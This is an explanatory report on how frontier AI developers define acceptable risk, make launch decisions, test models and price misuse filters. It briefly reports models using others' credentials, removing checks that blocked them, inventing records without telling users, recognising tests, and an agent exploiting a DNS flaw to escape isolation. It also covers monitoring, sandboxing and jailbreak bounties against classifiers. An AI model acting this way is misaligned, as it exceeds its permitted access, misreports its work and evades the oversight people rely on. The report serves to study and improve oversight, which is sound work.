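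OpenAI's promise to hold back a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks sounds similar, but has no equivalent of the "grossly disproportionate" test.

### Benefits that outweigh the risks

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. Earlier versions of the policy instead tied each capability level to the protections Anthropic would need to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

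One advantage of weighing benefits is that it counts what people lose when a company holds a model back. A filter that blocks vaccine research may also lead to deaths, and a capability threshold doesn't take that into account. But it is hard to compare a speculative gain with a speculative catastrophe. More capable models usually offer larger potential benefits, so the same rule can justify taking more risk as models improve. The people who would suffer in a disaster may also gain little from the product, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

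Outsiders can examine the argument for going ahead but cannot measure whether it is right. Anthropic requires a full outside review in only two cases: when a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

Anthropic said when it introduced its risk reports that they would "quantify risk". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses verbal ratings of likelihood for its main claims about misaligned models. For example, it rates severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic's tests have missed as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall risk depends on how these two judgements combine, so a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% will reach a very different estimate from one who takes it to mean 10%.

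### What five companies have written

The phrases below come from the frameworks themselves and from quotations in METR's comparison and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Text | Operative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Risks must be "justified by corresponding benefits" |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | No release of a High model until risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
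| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Thresholds mark "heightened risk of severe harm" |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Development stops if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and "cannot be mitigated" |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

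Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their wording since December 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun replacing its framework. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later, and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

Meta's wording comes closest to an automatic stop, but the company could argue that a model does not "uniquely" enable an attack if other tools would also work. The word "may" makes xAI's promise optional. Google DeepMind does not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm", and said that its thresholds for misaligned models were exploratory and had no "explicit risk acceptance criteria".

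Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard to the industry. When a model can help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. For models that could help well-resourced teams create new weapons, it promises only some of the protections it recommends. It also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

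### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas, which were how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise decisions about them. One of two researchers gave each initial score, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

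Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%, followed by Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from their competitors.

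Even that imaginary company would have scored only 39% on analysing risk, which includes setting a tolerable level. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would accept, with 22%, and most companies scored below 10%. Meta did well partly because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. None of the twelve companies described a process for choosing its limit, and none set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past them. In the worked example, changing that rate raised expected deaths from 0.1 to 63.

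The companies also had almost no provisions for identifying kinds of risk they had not already listed. The median score for protections against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in these documents, so a company with excellent unpublished practices could score badly. A company could also earn credit for a clear threshold that was too high to catch anything dangerous. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study is therefore a poor guide to which company is safest, but it is good evidence that an outsider could not predict from these frameworks what most companies would do. Anthropic has since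 rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to the earlier version.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that signs must say how it will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. It does this mainly by defining tiers of risk.

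Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, requires the company to base its risk tiers on what models can do, though the company may also use risk estimates or evidence about how models tend to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. Otherwise, a model could pass the highest tier and the company would have no further tier to measure it against. The company must also explain why staying within its tiers would keep the risk acceptable.

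The code also requires a safety margin. A company must allow for the possibility that a model will gain abilities after testing, that the tests missed something, or that attackers will defeat the safeguards. If the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable with this margin included, it should not proceed until it has fixed the problem. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but lets the company decide its size.

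Anthropic's experience suggests that a precise margin would be hard to verify. Its first policy called for tests with a "buffer" large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to show that the buffer was this large, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal because models' abilities were improving smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

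Some developers now keep their legal commitments in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit European and Californian rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk to other documents. Readers therefore need both sets of documents to tell what a company must do from what it intends to do.

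### The dispute over numbers

Critics object that a company with a vague limit can look at a finished model, see what a delay would cost and then decide that the risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure but said that OpenAI generally did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

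xAI provides the most awkward example. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The study does not establish why xAI took them out. But outsiders could see the change only because the draft had been specific, which is a good argument for writing numbers down. It also shows that a number offers little protection if the company can delete it.

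Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, and others defend rougher rules. They argue that companies should adopt thresholds early and revise them as they learn, because a mature science of AI risk may arrive too late to be useful. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, adds that the company could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

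The history of nuclear power partly supports this view. American utilities had been running commercial reactors for almost thirty years when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. If the industry had waited for those numbers, it would have had no safety rules for decades. But reactor operators could learn from accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters might be global or irreversible, which would leave much less chance to learn from them.

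Defenders also say that an exact probability would be false precision. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will show when a model has crossed a threshold. The worked example partly supports the defenders. A company that published "1 in 10,000" without its assumptions would be claiming knowledge it did not have.

This objection is strong against publishing a single confident number but weaker against publishing a range. A developer could report that its estimate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 160, and that nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how often attackers defeat its safeguards. Readers would learn how little the company knew and which experiment to ask for next. The developer could also set limits on things it can measure, such as how many hours skilled testers need to get past a filter, without claiming to know the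 yearly chance of a pandemic. The immaturity of the science does less to explain why companies are reluctant to set even these limits.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry in late 2026. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Shared thresholds would make it harder for a company to change its own threshold when a model came close to it. But perplexity depends on the test text, so developers would have to agree on which text to use. It also measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how they behave and how well their developers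 protect them.

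## How test results become a decision

Someone has to apply a company's definition of acceptable risk to a particular model, usually with a launch approaching and mixed test results. Evaluators test the model and write a report. A review group reads it and recommends what to do, an executive decides, and the board can review the decision.

The people who run the tests rarely have the power to stop a launch. At OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to launch, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other member of staff decide together. Each company's board can overrule the decision, but it stands if the board does nothing.

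### OpenAI

OpenAI first decides whether a launch needs a new assessment. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires one if the model could plausibly cross a capability threshold and no existing report on safeguards covers the resulting risk. This requirement applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to any agent for internal use that substantially advances what the company's systems can do. A smaller copy of a model already judged to be below the High threshold ordinarily doesn't need a new assessment.

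Evaluators then run automated tests, for which they have chosen warning scores in advance. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from across the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment.

If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

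OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot insist on its recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without consulting SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" under the company's framework. The same leaders appoint SAG's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles the group's position when the members cannot agree. Members may therefore have to contradict the people who appointed them.

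Under the framework, SAG should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless delays, but it means that safety reviewers have to start weighing disruption before the executives do, even though the executives will probably consider it anyway.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision. The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It can now halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he could not say whether it had ever halted or changed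 a release, so outsiders do not know whether it has used its powers in this way.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, but they do not have to coincide with a launch. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. The officer's duties include approving these decisions, so the officer can apparently refuse, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two.

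The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, normally receive the report after those two have approved it. They also receive the internal criticism, so management cannot show them only its own conclusions. Both bodies must approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check covers the argument a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. But it applies only if someone judges that marginal risk played a "major role", and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation.

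For internal deployment, the default is to deploy the model first and explain the decision later. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. In its next Risk Report, the company must discuss how it made the decision to deploy and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The company can learn from these reviews, but they come too late to prevent an accident in the first week of use.

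Outside review also tends to come late. When the policy calls for a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear more than five weeks after the two executives made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

### Whether the Trust could stop a launch

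Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. Under this design, investors who buy ordinary shares in a public listing do not vote on those seats.

The founders' votes would still matter for the remaining seats and for the Trust's rules. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but did not give the percentage. If it were 80%, for example, founders holding just over 20% of the votes could block a change that every other shareholder supported. They could also vote with other shareholders to weaken the Trust.

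The founders influence a particular launch mainly through their jobs. The policy requires approval from two people, one of whom is Dario Amodei. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the other approver's post to Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, so at that point both approvers were founders.

The Trust can stop a launch directly only if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise, it can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, powers that Anthropic says the Trust gained in April 2026. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. If the Trust objected to a launch and management went ahead anyway, it would have to work through the directors it elects, who could order a halt or replace the chief executive. That would be slow and very public, but it could still be worth doing after a launch because Anthropic can withdraw a released model.

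### Google DeepMind

METR lists internal and external oversight among the common elements of frontier safety policies, but some companies explain it in much more detail than others. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives less detail than the other two policies. It names three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Senior Google DeepMind staff led the first two in 2025.

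Formally, the councils have more power than SAG. Once a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may not make it generally available until "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If no council has approved the safety case, the model should therefore not become generally available. But the framework does not specify which council decides, or what happens if Google's chief executive disagrees with its decision.

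| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly advise | Evaluators and SAG | Internal experts and outside reviewers | Evaluators |
| Can block a launch | Chief executive, board and its safety committee | Chief executive and apparently the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board; the Trust in marginal-risk cases | The responsible council, once a model reaches a critical level |
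| If nobody objects | The chief executive's decision stands | The two executives' decision stands | The model waits for the council's approval |
| Controls the launch date | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive, with the officer's approval | Not specified |

None of the three companies has a separate official whose job is to set the launch date on safety grounds. In practice, whoever can approve a launch can also decide whether the testers get another month. At OpenAI, that person also decides how much staff and money go into improving the safeguards.

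### Who has to prove what

All these bodies have a harder job because tests don't give clear answers. In a trial of whether a model helps novices with a biology task, again with invented numbers, 30 of 100 people succeed without the model and 38 of 100 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +21 points.

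The result is consistent with both no effect and a large one, so whether a company could release the model depends on what it requires proof of. It could release the model if it requires proof of danger, but not if it requires proof of safety. Recruiting 400 people for each group would halve the width of the interval, but the trial would take longer and cost more.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports the cautious approach, at least as a practice. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. When a test is too weak to rule this out, the company has to add protections it may not need, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

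This approach eventually stops being useful, because companies can rule out fewer dangers as models improve, and the threshold no longer separates one model from another. Anthropic had roughly reached this point with automated research by February 2026. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it also wrote a sabotage risk report, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

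Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, it has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the burden of proof for that decision is less clear. OpenAI's SAG must be "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before it recommends release, but the framework does not define how confident. OpenAI does record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion, so a later reviewer can check its reasoning.

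### Limits of the evidence

A test shows what a model did for one group of testers on one occasion, and attackers may do better. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might get out of the model later. The warning scores help make decisions consistent, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can also consider how good the test was, so the decision always depends partly on judgement.

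A different problem is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. If testers watch it complete 1,000 tasks, they have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by looking for the situations most likely to cause failures, but they have to guess what those situations are.

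OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a way to automate that search. OpenAI gives AI "auditors" a lot of computing power and lets them change a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These results show that a model can behave badly under some conditions, but not how often customers will create those conditions, which is what an executive deciding on a launch would most like to know.

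Models also recognise many tests as tests, which can make them look better or worse than they are. Some models often reason about what a test is trying to measure, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In one OpenAI study, models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A company therefore cannot correct for this problem simply by adjusting all its results in the cautious direction. The tests were still somewhat informative, since models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in real use.

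To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When the task involves tools, another model simulates what the tools would return. Inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test, and more capable models are better at detecting them. So SAG cannot safely approve a model on the grounds that a similar test worked for its predecessor, because the new model may recognise the test.

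In July 2026, OpenAI found that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed new kinds of failure in a model designed to work on problems for a long time. The failures appeared after it gave a limited number of staff access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Limited internal use exposed the problem before a general release, but a company that finds failures this way is running part of its safety testing on its own systems.

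### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a new reasoning model. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

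OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods. A few days later it published the framework that still governs SAG, in which it wrote that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report on that framework, linked the changes to competitive pressure and noted the accusation that the company was lowering its standards.

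Both sides were partly right. Computers can run a thousand coding problems in an afternoon, and doing this by hand would not make anyone safer. But recruiting 400 novices for a laboratory trial takes longer, and people need time to invent attacks that the automated tests do not already contain. Automation therefore saves the most time in testing for dangers that the company already understands.

There is little public evidence that outside testers now get more time, and some told Axios in 2026 that they get less. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum number of days for testing before a release, so testers who run out of time have no rule to appeal to.

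A fixed timetable can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations at least every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had completed one round three days late, saying the extra time had allowed better work. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favor frequency over quality. The change was sensible, but it did not guarantee testers any particular amount of time with a finished model.

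OpenAI's staff use models inside the company before release, which partly makes up for short testing because they give a model more varied work than a test can cover. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may use models differently from its customers.

### Disputed approvals

Some disputes are about whether a review happened at all. Before OpenAI had SAG, a safety board it shared with Microsoft, its main investor, was supposed to review important releases. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that this board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and some of OpenAI's directors learned of the test from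 an employee in a hallway.

Hagey also described a disagreement about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the safety board's review. When she asked OpenAI's top lawyer, he said he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm concluded that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding is OpenAI's best answer to the claim that the board removed Altman over unsafe products, but it does not settle whether he described the approvals accurately. A board that relies on its chief executive's word about safety reviews is in a weak position once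 it stops trusting him.

A later dispute is about who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

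Separate specialists now lead work on different dangers, and Constantin notes that nobody disputes this. This division could improve the individual assessments, but it could also mean that nobody below SAG is responsible for noticing how the dangers combine, for example when a model that is good at hacking is also hard to monitor. The new arrangement's value depends on how well Jain and SAG do that job, which can't be judged from an organisation chart.

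OpenAI's handling of Astra, the first model it rated Critical, did not match its written process. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached it in cybersecurity. Later that month the company was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

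By default, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The company paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue in environments that met its new security requirements. One could call this a reasonable way to meet the rule, since OpenAI was writing the missing standard as it went. A critic could reply that a company writing a standard while its model is held up will find it hard to write one that the model fails.

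In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cited about 80 incidents, including the July attack, as evidence of "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. OpenAI had said in August that the July incident was only one reason it was tightening its standards, and that another was that its models were becoming more capable.

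### What OpenAI has required since November 2026

The July attack happened during testing, so a better report to SAG before a launch would not have prevented it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation, a goal it was still working towards.

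On 18 November, OpenAI set out what it now requires at each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

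During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models behind three layers of isolation. One limits what the model is allowed to do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the outermost cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses. It also monitors everything that frontier models produce at this stage.

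Before staff can use a model outside this isolation, OpenAI must test the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see what the new model would have done. The company also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

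OpenAI treats internal use as a large increase in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. By default, staff who use Codex must also use Auto-Review, a tool that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI continues to monitor its models during internal use, paying particular attention to any that send data outside the company.

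A general release requires more safety tests and another round of automated attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss.

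These gates cover the weakest stages of the old process, but they leave much to the same people as before. 日本時事新聞 reports that SAG *may* examine the decision at each stage, so its involvement is not automatic. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

Some of the most useful changes set what happens by default when nobody makes a decision. OpenAI has built a central system, called the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, whether or not the researcher has added an off switch to their own program. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. By contrast, a launch can go ahead elsewhere in the company's process if the overseers say nothing.

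The company had already moved in this direction in August. Help Net Security reports that when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An incident on 20 September suggests that this is hard to follow. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the agent. If the August rule applied to this alert, they missed its deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent blocks. The system now automatically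 stops the work and calls the security team when a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet.

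## What safeguards against misuse cost

A developer that releases a model with dangerous abilities usually relies on filters to stop most people from using them. Those filters take computing power and block some customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has made its filters far cheaper to run since 2025, so blocking innocent customers is now the harder problem.

### How a filter works

Most of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds them. Staff write rules about what to block and allow, prepare examples based on the rules, and train the classifier on those examples.

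Once a model is on sale, a classifier can check the customer's request, the model's answer, or both together. It scores roughly how likely the exchange is to be harmful and updates the score as the model writes. If the score rises above the developer's cut-off, the system stops the answer or passes the request to a less capable model.

No cut-off gets every case right, because legitimate and harmful requests can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Lowering the cut-off blocks more would-be attackers, but also more scientists like these. Anthropic deliberately sets its cut-off low enough to block some biology requests that are very likely harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

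### Ten million requests a day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers send a model ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and about ten million legitimate ones. The developer is choosing between a cautious and a permissive cut-off.

| | Cautious cut-off | Permissive cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 80% |
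| Share of legitimate requests refused | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests caught each day | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed each day | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests refused each day | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |

Harmful requests are so rare that, under either cut-off, nearly all the requests the filter refuses are legitimate. Even with the permissive cut-off, it refuses about 60 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

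Moving from the permissive cut-off to the cautious one catches 15 more harmful requests and refuses 45,000 more legitimate ones, or 3,000 wrong refusals for each extra catch. If a wrong refusal costs $1 in lost work and goodwill, the cautious cut-off is worthwhile when a missed harmful request does more than $3,000 of damage on average. Most missed requests would do no damage, but if one in a million led to a $10 billion disaster, the average would be $10,000, and the cautious cut-off would be better for society.

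A developer might still prefer the permissive cut-off. If it bears 1% of the total loss, as the company did in the earlier example of a model theft, a missed request costs it an average of $100, far less than the $3,000 it would spend to catch one more. Customers never see the cut-off, so a company could loosen it and outsiders would notice little except that the model refused fewer requests.

### How filters became cheaper

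*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's first large test of these filters, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company that spent $1 billion a year running its model for customers would have spent another $237 million on computing alone. To measure the effect on ordinary users, Anthropic tested the filters on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

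A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut most of that cost in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They began with a stronger but more expensive filter, a single classifier that judges each answer in light of the request. Then they put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only the suspicious part. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a request it passes on gets a closer look rather than a refusal. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what the large classifier would cost if it checked everything.

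The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and the system judged those exchanges on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

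The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious flaws found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One large classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

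If the 2025 design still added 23.7% to the computing bill, the probe version would add about 0.8%. The company with the $1 billion bill would pay about $8 million extra instead of $237 million.

Refusals fell much less than the headline drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the fall about a third. The two middle systems refused fewer requests than the final one. At ten million requests a day, the final system would refuse about 5,000, the same as the permissive cut-off in the example.

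To measure the strength of its safeguards, Anthropic offered testers bounties to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half the detail of an unfiltered model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw and no method that worked on all eight questions.

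One flaw is too few to say much about how the rate changed from the 2025 design, which had 13 in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also defeated the two-classifier version across the board, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The study is therefore better evidence that the filters became cheaper than that they became harder to beat.

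Cheaper filters let a developer afford to check every exchange and spend some of the savings on a better classifier for the suspicious few per cent. Under a rule like Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable", the developer would struggle to argue that a filter adding 0.8% to its computing bill was too expensive, though it could still argue that the filter refused too many customers. Lower computing costs do little to stop a filter from refusing a virologist whose honest request looks just like a weapon-maker's.

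### Blocking a whole subject

Some professions get most of the refusals, which an average refusal rate doesn't show. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, less than three months after limiting a model of the same class to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology. Anthropic admitted at the launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said they would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This was a small nuisance for programmers, but biologists could hardly use the model's best abilities.

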